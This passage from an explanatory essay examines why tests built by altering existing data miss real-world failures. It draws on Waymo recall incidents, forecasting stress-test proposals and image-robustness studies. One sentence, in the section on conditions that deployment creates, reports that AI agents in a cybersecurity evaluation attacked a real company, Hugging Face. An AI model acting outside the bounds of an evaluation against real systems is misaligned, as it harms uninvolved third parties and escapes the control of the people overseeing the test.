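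There is less evidence on very large systems because each experiment requires many training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to an existing set of five, but its largest model has 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On some tasks, even the ordinary score is unstable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that scores on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a variance of 12.83 across five random seeds, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points.

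*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the finding to comparisons of medical-imaging models. In simulations it calls preliminary, variation between random seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

Other researchers train models that fit the same data in different ways, so that someone can choose between them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses this approach to measure underspecification and to build models that do better on unfamiliar data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several predictors to disagree on unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. The method needs examples from outside the original data because that data cannot distinguish between the predictors.

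### What the tester's data can contain

Information theory offers a more general version of the argument. Mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), measures how much knowing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*. Let *W* be the relevant facts about the world, including what traffic officers do. Let *X* be the tester's data, *K* the knowledge built into the transformations, and *S* the finished test suite. If the tester makes *S* from *X* and *K* alone, with or without the help of random numbers, the data-processing inequality applies:

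*I*(*W*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*, *K*)

Altered data can contain only information about the world that came from the original data or the transformations. The transformations may contribute a lot. A good fog program encodes how fog scatters light, and a program that pastes officers into street scenes encodes someone's knowledge that officers direct traffic.

A ready-made image generator also brings in the data its developers trained it on. Stable Diffusion, which Maryam and colleagues used, was trained on a huge collection of pictures, so *X* has to include that collection. Such a generator can probably draw an officer at a junction, but only if someone prompts it to.

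The inequality ignores how much computation it takes to learn from data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this makes it a poor guide to what a real observer can learn. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It started from simple rules and used no human games, so classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike mutual information about the world, epiplexity can increase when a program processes the data.

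Altering data may likewise help testers notice patterns that were hard to see in the original. But the comparison with AlphaZero is limited, because the rules of a board game determine every position that can arise, while a thousand photographs do not determine everything that can happen in a city. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

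The inequality also places no such limit on what testers can learn about the *model*, because the model's outputs are new observations. Speth and colleagues' search showed which types of traffic sign a classifier was most likely to get wrong, which nobody could have learned from the photographs alone. If another company trained the model on different data, its outputs may even contain information about the world that the tester lacks, but the tester would still need another way to check whether they were right.

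### What if every edit is allowed?

The reachable set is limited partly because testers restrict their transformations. A digital photograph is a list of numbers, so a program that can set each number to any value can turn any seed into any picture, including one of an officer at a junction. Inserting and deleting letters can turn any sentence into any other. If testers allowed every edit, *R* would include every possible input, and the argument that some scenarios are out of reach would seem to fail.

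This objection is correct in principle, but the larger reachable set has little practical use. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Even for the 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits that researchers use in simple experiments, the number of possible images has about 1,900 digits. Riccio and Tonella explain that only a tiny portion of the possible images mean anything for a given task.

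No program can search a space of this size without guidance. Many programs steer towards inputs on which the model fails, but they can collect large numbers of "failures" on images that the model was never supposed to handle. For example, an animal classifier shown a picture of a car will still name an animal. To steer towards traffic officers, a program would need somebody to supply examples or a description of them, as with the program that pastes officers into street scenes.

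With unrestricted edits, the tester also loses the test oracle, which supplies the correct answer for each test. Testers usually keep edits small because the seed image's label then probably still applies. If a program can change anything in the image, the label "red light, stop" may no longer fit, and someone has to inspect each image and decide what the car should do.

### How often generated tests are invalid

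Even restricted edits can spoil a test. Riccio and Tonella call an image *valid* if a person can confidently assign it to one of the task's categories. A valid image can still have the wrong label if the edits have changed which category it belongs to.

In one study, 220 people judged images from five test generators, each of which altered images until a classifier changed its answer. On average, 96% of the handwritten digit images and 81% of the house number photographs were valid, excluding images on which the two assessors disagreed. Only 38% of the valid house number images still showed the original digit.

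People recognised 90% of the house-number images from one generator, Sinvad, as digits, but only 9% of the recognisable ones still showed the 5 that Sinvad had started with. At least one looked like a 1, and the test records a failure when a classifier correctly answers "1" for such an image. These percentages are rough because the study used only one category per task and only 20 pizza photographs per generator.

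Maryam and colleagues ran a similar study with 364 assessors and found large differences between tasks. They looked for errors by a house-number classifier using Stable Diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. At the larger of two step sizes, it produced 95 apparent failures. Both assessors accepted 22 of these images as valid, and only four showed the intended digit. With pizza photographs, the same method produced 73 apparent failures. All were valid, and 63 still showed pizza.

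Larger edits can find more real failures, but they also produce more unusable cases that testers have to weed out. A simpler generator of handwritten digits produced only four apparent failures with small steps, and two of them were valid with the correct label. With steps ten times as large, it produced 99 apparent failures, of which 36 were valid with the correct label. For pictures of teddy bears, though, all three types of generator produced a higher share of valid images with the larger steps.

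High rates of invalid tests are avoidable, at least for some tasks. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language models and an image generator to alter pictures, reports that people found the original label still correct for 299 of 300 images. In the driving scenes that people judged, the alterations preserved the road in 98.9% of cases, vehicles in all cases, and pedestrians in 84.6%, though the pedestrian figure is based on only 13 cases. But *DILLEMA* aims for edits that leave the label correct, and adding an officer who overrides a red light would make it wrong.

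For text, *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) screened sentences that programs had altered to fool language models. For most of the programs, screening removed more than 85% of the sentences. About 60% to 80% dropped out for reasons such as failing to fool other models, so the removal rate does not measure how many sentences were invalid. Human reviewers also rejected sentences whose meaning had changed or become unclear.

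Cho and colleagues found that faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms in their tests of language models. In one case, a program meant to introduce a spelling mistake changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Repeating a test does not reliably expose such mistakes. When the researchers ran failed tests ten times, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty alterations recurred every time, while at most 11% of those caused by a faulty comparison of answers did.

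Because checking by hand is slow, some testers use automated filters, which often reject images that look too different from the model's training data. Riccio and Tonella found that two such filters agreed with people 78% of the time. But when one generator redrew house numbers in black and white, people considered 61% of the results valid, while one filter accepted 1% of them and the other accepted none. Filters like these can discard valid tests because they are unfamiliar, which further reduces the range of scenarios that altered data can cover.

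### When a result extends beyond *R*

Testers can sometimes draw conclusions about inputs far from anything they have tested, but they need to know how those inputs relate to the tested ones, both in the world and in how the system handles them. For example, rotating a photograph does not change whether a lesion is cancerous, but it sometimes changed the decisions of Young and colleagues' classifiers.

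Known physics can connect tested conditions to untested ones. With constant braking force, a car's braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed, so a car that stops within 7 metres from 36 km/h will need about 28 metres from 72 km/h on the same surface. An engineer can rely on this calculation without testing every speed, but not for braking on ice, where the tyres grip less. The calculation covers only the brakes and tyres, not whether the vision system will notice the obstacle in time.

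Symmetry can also extend a test result to untested inputs. Cho and colleagues give the example *x*² = (−*x*)². If a program discards the minus sign before it squares a number, a correct result for 3 guarantees a correct result for −3. Developers can also design an image classifier so that rotating the picture by a quarter turn cannot change its answer, and a test of one position then covers all four. Training on rotated copies encourages the same behaviour but does not guarantee it.

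Monotonicity means that an output only moves in one direction as an input increases. Suppose developers build a prostate cancer model so that its estimated risk can never fall as a blood marker rises, with everything else equal. If the model refers a patient with a marker level of 10 for further tests, it must also refer an otherwise identical patient with a level of 40. The second referral is correct too, provided a higher level really means a higher risk. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* discusses shape constraints and isotonic regression, two related families of methods for building this kind of knowledge into a model.

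Without such a constraint, monotonicity may be only a plausible guess. The CT classifier described earlier did better with simulated noise than without it, so a system that copes with heavy noise may not cope with light noise.

A justified extension makes *R* larger and so reduces the unmeasured part of the risk. Suppose a sound argument extends *R* in the earlier example to cover half of the situations outside it, with the same failure rate of 0.001. *P*(not *R*) then falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and the highest possible total falls from 0.02098 to 0.01099. The traffic officer would probably still be outside *R*, because no physical law, symmetry or monotonic relationship connects the colour of a traffic light to the meaning of a raised hand.

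## The kinds of scenario such tests miss

The traffic officer is outside the reachable set because no photograph shows one and no transformation adds one. Other scenarios may be missing because the data contains every element but never all of them together, or because the danger depends on the order of events, which still images do not record. Missing scenarios fall into roughly six kinds, and a real incident often belongs to more than one.

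Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has left an unusually detailed public record of such incidents. In 2026 it recalled its cars because of problems with flooded roads, freeway construction zones and police hand signals. For a driverless taxi, a recall usually means new software or limits on where the car may go. Manufacturers must describe each defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, which publishes their reports.

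The public record describes what the cars did on the road but not what Waymo had tested beforehand. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a company spokesperson called the latest recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology, but did not describe any tests. Waymo may never have tested these situations, or it may have tested them and its cars passed. The incidents therefore illustrate kinds of scenario that altered data can miss, but they do not prove a gap in Waymo's test suite.

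### New objects or conditions

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the flood was in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, and that Waymo said nobody was hurt.

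A program that adds rain to photographs of dry streets changes how the road looks, but it cannot produce a flood, which also affects whether a car can use the road. The tester would need a transformation that covers the lane with standing water of a chosen depth and changes the correct response from "drive on" to "stop".

Roads flood often enough for a tester to think of including a flooded street, and an image editor can add the water to a photograph of a dry one. Depth is harder to represent because water 5 centimetres deep can look much the same as water 50 centimetres deep, and the original photograph may not show how far the road dips. The tester would have to measure the road or choose a depth, then decide how deep is too deep for the car being tested.

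Even a good picture of a flood might not have revealed the fault. Waymo's car detected the water but responded wrongly, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it noticed the flood. The recall report limits the defect to faster roads, so the car might also have passed a full driving test on a flooded side street.

### New combinations of familiar elements

A test suite can include every element of a dangerous scenario without ever combining them. Twenty elements can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all, even before their positions on the road are varied. Some combinations also behave differently from their parts. Geo News notes that Waymo once recalled cars because their software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. Tow trucks and cars are both common, but a car being towed may face one direction while moving in another.

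Freeway construction zones also consist mostly of familiar things, such as cones, signs and merging traffic. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger told reporters that his car sped up among construction signs and lights (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

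According to the recall report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second problem arises when hazards occur together. A car might stay out of coned-off areas on an empty road and avoid a swerving lorry on an open one, and so pass separate tests of each, yet still drive through the cones when that is the easiest way round the lorry.

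The tester could build the missing test by taking a recording of the lorry and inserting a line of cones where the car would normally swerve. This edit is easy for anyone who can already add cones to a scene. Choosing this pair from all the others and finding the correct answer are harder. One recording is labelled "avoid the lorry" and the other "stay out of the closed lane", but the labels don't show which matters more. Waymo had to settle that question in a software update, which gives construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards.

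Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The June update may not have fully worked, or the cars may have met a new arrangement of signs, cones and traffic. Waymo attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances", which fits either explanation.

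### Sequences in which earlier events matter

Sometimes the correct action depends on something that is no longer in view. Waymo's hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. The fullest public account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, in which the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies summarises the company's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

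*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes a shorter account from Waymo. The company confirms that the car followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily hid the officer, but it does not confirm the other details. AutoSpies suggests that the car "apparently forgot" the order to stay put, but that is the site's own interpretation. The software may instead have stored the order and given it too little weight once the road looked clear.

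Photographs of traffic officers would not have been enough to expose this fault, because the car obeyed the officer it could see. Let *o<sub>t</sub>* be what the sensors detect at time *t*, and let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the car's action. The correct action depends on the whole history:

*h<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*)

Two histories can lead to the same view of a clear intersection and a green light. The car may go if no officer has been there, but it must stay if an officer has just told it to wait and a passing van now hides the officer. A tester therefore can't attach one correct label to that final view, however many altered copies the program makes.

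The missing transformation would take a recording in which an officer signals the car to wait, insert a van that hides the officer for a few seconds, and keep "wait" as the correct answer until the officer signals again. Hiding an object is one of the simpler edits, and engineers know that vehicles block views, but the tester also needs a recording of an officer stopping traffic and has to realise that the order still applies while the officer is hidden. A program that labels each frame separately would mark those frames "clear". Engineers can also think of this test without a recording, by asking how a car might lose track of an instruction.

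A test can also miss a failure by ending too soon. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involved cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Some set off again before the bus turned off the lights or withdrew the arm. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have counted both the school-bus and hand-signal cases as successes.

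Replay becomes unreliable in a longer test because a recording from a car that stayed stopped cannot show what the car would have seen if it had rolled into an intersection, or how other drivers would have reacted.

### Linked failures with a common cause

A program that adds faults at random will rarely produce several serious ones together, but a single cause can easily produce several at once. Suppose very high demand, generator breakdowns and sensor outages each affect a power grid on 1% of days. If they are independent, all three coincide on one day in a million.

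Now suppose that a severe storm hits on one day in 1,000, and that each kind of trouble has a 90% chance of occurring that day. Each is slightly rarer on other days, so it still occurs on 1% of days overall. All three now coincide on about 0.073% of days, or 730 times as often. A tester who looked at each kind of trouble separately would see no difference between the two grids.

Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021, is the main example in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, a position paper on models that predict quantities such as electricity demand. The storm brought record demand for heating, froze generating equipment and led to linked sensor outages. A blackout lasting days affected millions of people. The paper contrasts these events with forecasting models' low errors on held-out data. It does not report their errors during the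 storm, so the example is better evidence of how faults combine than of how badly any model performed.

To imitate such a storm, a transformation would have to start with the cold and derive its effects in order. Lower temperatures raise demand, freeze equipment and reduce supply, and the resulting outages cut off some of the readings the forecasting model needs. A forecasting team could probably estimate the rise in demand from its own records, but modeling the other effects requires knowledge of power plants and sensor networks. A team that worked only from past demand could scale up the heating load and still give the model a complete set of readings from a grid with plenty of power.

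### Changes in rules or in other people's behaviour

People sometimes change the rule that made a seed's original answer correct. Police in California do this on freeways with a "traffic break", which Hogan describes from experience in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so workers can clear debris or an accident further ahead. When a Waymo car met a traffic break in 2026, it tried to drive past, briefly using the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers.

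During a traffic break, officers impose a temporary rule by the way they drive, while the lane markings and posted speed limit stay the same. A tester could start with a recording of a slow vehicle on an open freeway, replace the vehicle with a weaving patrol car, and change the correct response from "overtake when safe" to "stay behind".

Whether a tester would think of a traffic break depends partly on where the tester has lived. Hogan had never heard of one before he moved to California, but he slowed down when he first encountered one because the officer's intention seemed obvious. Traffic breaks are routine for the police and many local drivers, so the tester could have learned about them by asking those people.

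The COVID-19 lockdowns were harder to anticipate. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* notes that previously well-calibrated models of electricity demand then made errors several times their usual size, as consumption patterns changed for a sustained period. In 2019 a tester could easily have reduced every demand figure by a fifth, but a lockdown also moves demand from offices to homes and changes the hours at which people use power. Repeating Sunday data for several weeks might have come closer, but the tester would first have had to imagine a reason for a whole country to stay at home. The tester would also have had to invent the correct answers for the forecasts, because the demand recorded after the original data would no longer apply.

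### Conditions that deployment creates

Some scenarios cannot appear in data collected before a system enters service, because they depend on the system being there. When a power cut hit Waymo's service area in California, the company's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the worst of the outage, according to a filing published by the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator. Waymo cautioned that not all the stops were related to crossing intersections. In more than 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the cars or recall them to the depot.

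A two-minute stop by one car is minor, but hundreds of stops in the same area can obstruct traffic, including other robotaxis, and send many requests for help to the same small group of staff. A record of one car's journey doesn't show these effects. The missing transformation would put many copies of the driving software into one simulated city, cut the power and let the cars obstruct one another. Waymo knows its software and fleet size, so it could build such a test. It would have had much less evidence about how residents, police and its own staff would respond.

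Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so they can also repeat a mistake quickly. Five of the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars were also encountering more freeway situations, because the company had only added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles the year before, according to CBS News.

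Forecasts can change the conditions they predict. If a grid operator sees a forecast of a shortage and asks factories to use less power, demand may fall and make the forecast look wrong. A stress test made by altering records of past demand doesn't include this response unless the tester adds it.

Testing can also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked a real company, Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

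### Building the cause into the alteration

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* proposes a way to cover some of these scenarios while still starting from existing data. It identifies five blind spots in current tests of forecasting models.

1. The tests lack events with a realistic shape, such as a surge in demand that builds, peaks and fades.
2. They do not disturb the relationships between variables. Temperature and demand can each look normal even though demand has stopped rising when the temperature falls.
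3. They treat a lasting change in conditions and missing data as separate problems, although a crisis often causes both.
4. They do not let a fault spread from one part of a system to another.
5. They do not record the settings that make a case difficult. A large average error could reflect a severe shock, a long one or a broken relationship between variables, and the score alone does not distinguish between them.

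The paper sorts research on robust forecasting by how testers obtain difficult conditions and by whether those conditions have structure over time or between variables.

| | Sampled from a distribution | Built by a stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Unstructured** | Random noise and missing values | Adversarial attacks |
| **Structured** | Natural changes over time | The paper's proposed stress tests |

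Adversarial attacks are small changes that a program calculates to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Tests based on natural changes use real differences between periods, but the tester can't make the same change twice as severe. According to the paper, scenarios built from adjustable rules are missing, at least in forecasting, though developers of driverless cars already use them.

Independent random noise could produce a day-long surge by chance, so the paper goes too far when it claims that such noise cannot express an event with a shape. But if 24 hourly readings receive independent noise from a normal distribution, the chance that every reading rises by at least two standard deviations is roughly 1 in 10<sup>39</sup>, so no tester will ever generate enough cases to rely on it.

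The proposed remedy is the paper's failure operator, *φ*, which turns a record *X* into a stressed version *X*′ according to its settings, *Θ*:

*X*′ = *φ*(*X*; *Θ*)

Each test case comes with *X*′, the values the model should predict (*Y*′), the operator, its settings and a difficulty score that rises with the severity of the settings. The tester then reports the average error for each setting:

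error(*Θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*′), *Y*′) | *Θ*]

Here *f* is the forecasting model and *ℓ* measures the size of each error. For a winter storm, the settings might include how far the temperature falls, how much demand rises per degree, when generators freeze and how many sensors then fail. The tester could make the storm colder while leaving everything else the same, or turn off the sensor failures to see how much of the error they cause.

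This is still a data-driven stress test, because the paper requires the operator to start from a real or simulated record. But the operator must also encode a cause, such as a rule for what triggers a sudden jump in demand, how the jump spreads and how it fades. A setting for the jump's probability would not be enough. The added causal knowledge lets the test produce more scenarios, but only within the limits of that knowledge. For example, an operator that doesn't model generators freezing will produce a cold week in which every power plant works.

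One objection is that larger forecasting models will learn from so many past crises that such tests become unnecessary. The paper replies that the next crisis may be new, and that a model may do well on past ones because it memorised them. Altering a record at test time makes memorisation less useful, even if the model trained on the original record. But the paper also recommends basing the operators on documented failures, so a new kind of crisis can be missing from both the model's training data and the tester's catalogue of failures.

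Another objection is that real disasters make better tests than artificial ones. The paper argues that real disasters are too scarce to test each kind of failure thoroughly, and that an artificial case can preserve the structure that matters. The scarcity argument is convincing, but it would take experiments to show whether an operator has the right structure, and the paper reports none. The last objection is that developers will tune their models to the published settings. Testers can keep some combinations of settings secret, as the paper suggests, but a model could still improve on one operator's version of a storm without handling real storms any better.

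The correct answers become less certain too. If the operator only removes sensor readings, the actual demand is still the correct answer, so *Y*′ is the same as *Y*. If it makes the weather colder, the operator has to calculate how much power people would have used, because no record of that exists. If the calculation is wrong, the test may penalise a model whose forecast was right.

The formula also omits the forecast's effect on demand. *Y*′ does not depend on the model's prediction, so a forecast that leads factories to cut their consumption is tested against the same outcome as one that everyone ignores. To test that scenario, the tester would have to simulate how the grid operator responds to each forecast and how customers respond in turn.

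## Whether passing altered-data tests predicts performance on new data

The self-driving car that copes best with fog, blur and noise added to street photographs might also be the most likely to cope with a traffic officer, even though altering the photographs may never produce one. Researchers can look for such a link by testing many models on both altered and newly collected data, then checking whether the same models do well on both. A difference from the training data is called a *synthetic shift* if someone made it by changing existing items, and a *natural shift* if it comes from new, unaltered data, such as photographs with different weather, cameras or places.

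### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), the largest comparison of its time. The models predate today's vision-language systems, so the results are now historical evidence, but later studies still face the measurement problem the paper identified.

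They illustrate it with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5. It may have the higher score just because it is a better classifier in general. Comparing the drops is not enough either, because the drop to expect depends on a model's standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness*:

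*ρ*(*f*) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) − *β*(acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*))

Here acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*) is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, and acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function *β* gives the shifted-test accuracy that is normal for a model with a given accuracy on the standard test. To estimate *β*, the researchers took 78 models trained without any special method for robustness, converted each accuracy *x* to log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and fitted a straight line.

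Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test score 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% on the standard test score 81% on the shifted one. The first imaginary model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 81 = −5 points. With the same *β*, a model that fell from 80% to 68% and one that fell from 90% to 78% would both lose 12 points, but the one that started at 80% would match ordinary models with the same standard score, while the other would be 3 points below them.

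A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on both tests. The researchers therefore also measured *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model *f* into model *f*′:

*τ*(*f*′) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*′) − acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*)

A useful method should make both *ρ* and *τ* positive.

### Little transfer among older image classifiers

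Many of the 204 models had been trained to resist noise, blur or adversarial attacks, and several had high effective robustness to these synthetic shifts. Taori and colleagues checked whether they also had it on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had earlier helped collect by repeating the process behind the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, so a model's robustness to altered images was of little or no use in predicting its robustness to the new ones.

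Effective robustness varied little on ImageNetV2, which makes a weak correlation there less surprising. Standard accuracy predicted ordinary models' scores almost perfectly, and even the best of the highly accurate models had an effective robustness of only about 2 points. But the researchers reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts, including ObjectNet's unusual settings and viewpoints.

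Adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes calculated to fool it, was a partial exception. Two of the natural tests used video and scored a classifier by its worst answer across a run of frames that look nearly identical to a person. Adversarially trained models gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video test and 4.9 on the other. The training made answers more consistent from frame to frame, but it often left models less accurate overall on these tests than ordinary ones. For models based on the ResNet-50 network, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on the first test and −0.7 on the second.

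Adversarial training also helped with artistic renditions of familiar objects, such as paintings and sculptures. One model trained this way had 22.7 points of effective robustness on these images and was 5.7 points more accurate on them than the model it came from. DeepAugment, which trains on heavily altered images, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness when combined with another such method. Synthetic robustness therefore sometimes transferred to new data, but not reliably enough for a tester to assume it.

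Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help consistently. For example, a classifier trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Taori and colleagues averaged many corruptions but noted that some were much better predictors than others. A tester might therefore do better by choosing corruptions carefully. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) describes a way to choose them.

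The researchers began with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlapped. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on one also makes it more robust to the other. A clustering program then sorted the 40 into six groups with similar patterns of overlap. Five of the groups had an obvious theme (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour), while the sixth was a mixture. The researchers then tested 21 models on all 40 corruptions. The models' accuracy losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same group and 0.10 if they were in different groups.

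A test suite with ten kinds of noise and one colour change mostly measures robustness to noise. To see whether variety helped, the researchers drew thousands of random selections from six groups of corruptions and compared the results with those on five natural test sets. Six corruptions from two groups had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural tests, while six corruptions from six groups had 0.716. Three from each group, 18 in all, had 0.748. Selections that favoured some groups over others correlated less well.

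The best design beat two established sets of corruptions, ImageNet-C (0.702) and ImageNet-P (0.650). But the order reversed on ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-P scored 0.920, ImageNet-C 0.857 and the new selections 0.785. The researchers could not explain why. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-P (0.823) and ImageNet-C (0.807) also did slightly better than the new selections (0.796).

These correlations are much higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, but they measure something else. For most of the tests, Laugros and colleagues compared raw drops in accuracy, without subtracting the drop expected from a model's standard accuracy. They report that their models had comparable standard accuracy, though the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger network with extra training data. Some of the correlation may arise because more accurate classifiers lose less accuracy on both kinds of test.

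It is uncertain whether the selections would work for a shift that nobody has observed yet. In their favour, the researchers formed the six groups entirely from altered images and did not fit them to the natural test sets. Variety is also sensible for a tester who doesn't know what to expect. But the evidence that it improves prediction comes from five existing natural test sets, and on two of them the established sets predicted better. A tester facing an unknown shift can't tell whether it will behave like those two or like the other three. Even a correlation of 0.748 leaves about 44% of the variation between models unexplained. In addition, none of the 40 corruptions adds a new object or a new rule to the scene.

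### Newer models and real bad weather

In more recent comparisons, altered-data tests appear to predict real performance better. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models, which label every pixel in a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had all been trained on the same daylight street scenes. The researchers scored them on images altered with 15 types of artificial corruption and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The models' average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.759.

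The agreement depended heavily on the condition. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 for artificial changes in brightness compared with real night scenes. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of frost over the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better (0.680) than artificial fog did, so the corruption that looks most like the expected weather is not always the best predictor.

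Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions is too strong, given their own results for fog and night. They also correlate raw scores, so a model that is better at street scenes in general will tend to rank higher on both tests.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video. It used videos with artificial corruptions, including rain, snow, fog and darkness in driving scenes, and real driving footage from similar conditions. Some rankings reversed between the two sets. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) beat Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) by 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points in all four artificial conditions, but lost to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in all four real ones. The two sets use different scenes and questions, so the weather may not be the cause of the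 reversal. Still, a developer choosing between the two models based on the artificial test would have picked the one that did worse on real footage.

Most models did not swap places like this. Across all 23 models, overall accuracy on the corrupted videos has a correlation of about 0.87 with accuracy on the real footage, calculated from the published scores. But accuracy on the clean versions of the same videos predicts the real results just as well, with a correlation of about 0.88. These overall scores include videos of daily life as well as driving. The corruptions therefore added no visible predictive power to an ordinary test, which is the problem that effective robustness was designed to reveal.

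He and colleagues also trained a model on their artificial data. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%, a better result than most methods achieved in 2020. Some of the gain could have come from practice with the style of question. More training on the artificial data sometimes hurt. In one set of runs, a fourfold increase in training raised the score on artificial data from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered the score on real footage from 77.8% to 75.0%. Another version, trained with smaller adjustments at each step, scored almost the same on artificial data (87.3%) but nearly 7 points higher on real footage (81.8%), an example of the underspecification described earlier.

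The partial success of adversarial training has not carried over well to other tests either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including ordinary and adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On unaltered photographs that had fooled older classifiers, the adversarially trained versions averaged 34.17%, lower than ordinary CLIP. They also did worse on photographs of objects with misleading labels, such as a cup marked with the name of another object. The groups contain different numbers of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it gives no reason to treat resistance to calculated attacks as a sign of general robustness.

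Tests on artificial images can predict real results well when the images closely reproduce the actual task. *BYO-Eval* (2025) asked models to count the pieces in computer-drawn chess scenes and in photographs of the same arrangements. Most models performed very similarly on both, though for one smaller model the correlation was only 0.64. However, the artificial images were drawn from scratch rather than altered from existing ones, and photographs of a chessboard contain little unexpected variation.

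The 2020 conclusion therefore still largely holds, but it should be stated less strongly. Scores on altered data usually separate strong models from weak ones, as ordinary test scores do. But they are a poor basis for choosing between two similar models or for predicting how a model will handle a particular real condition.

### Replaying real conversations

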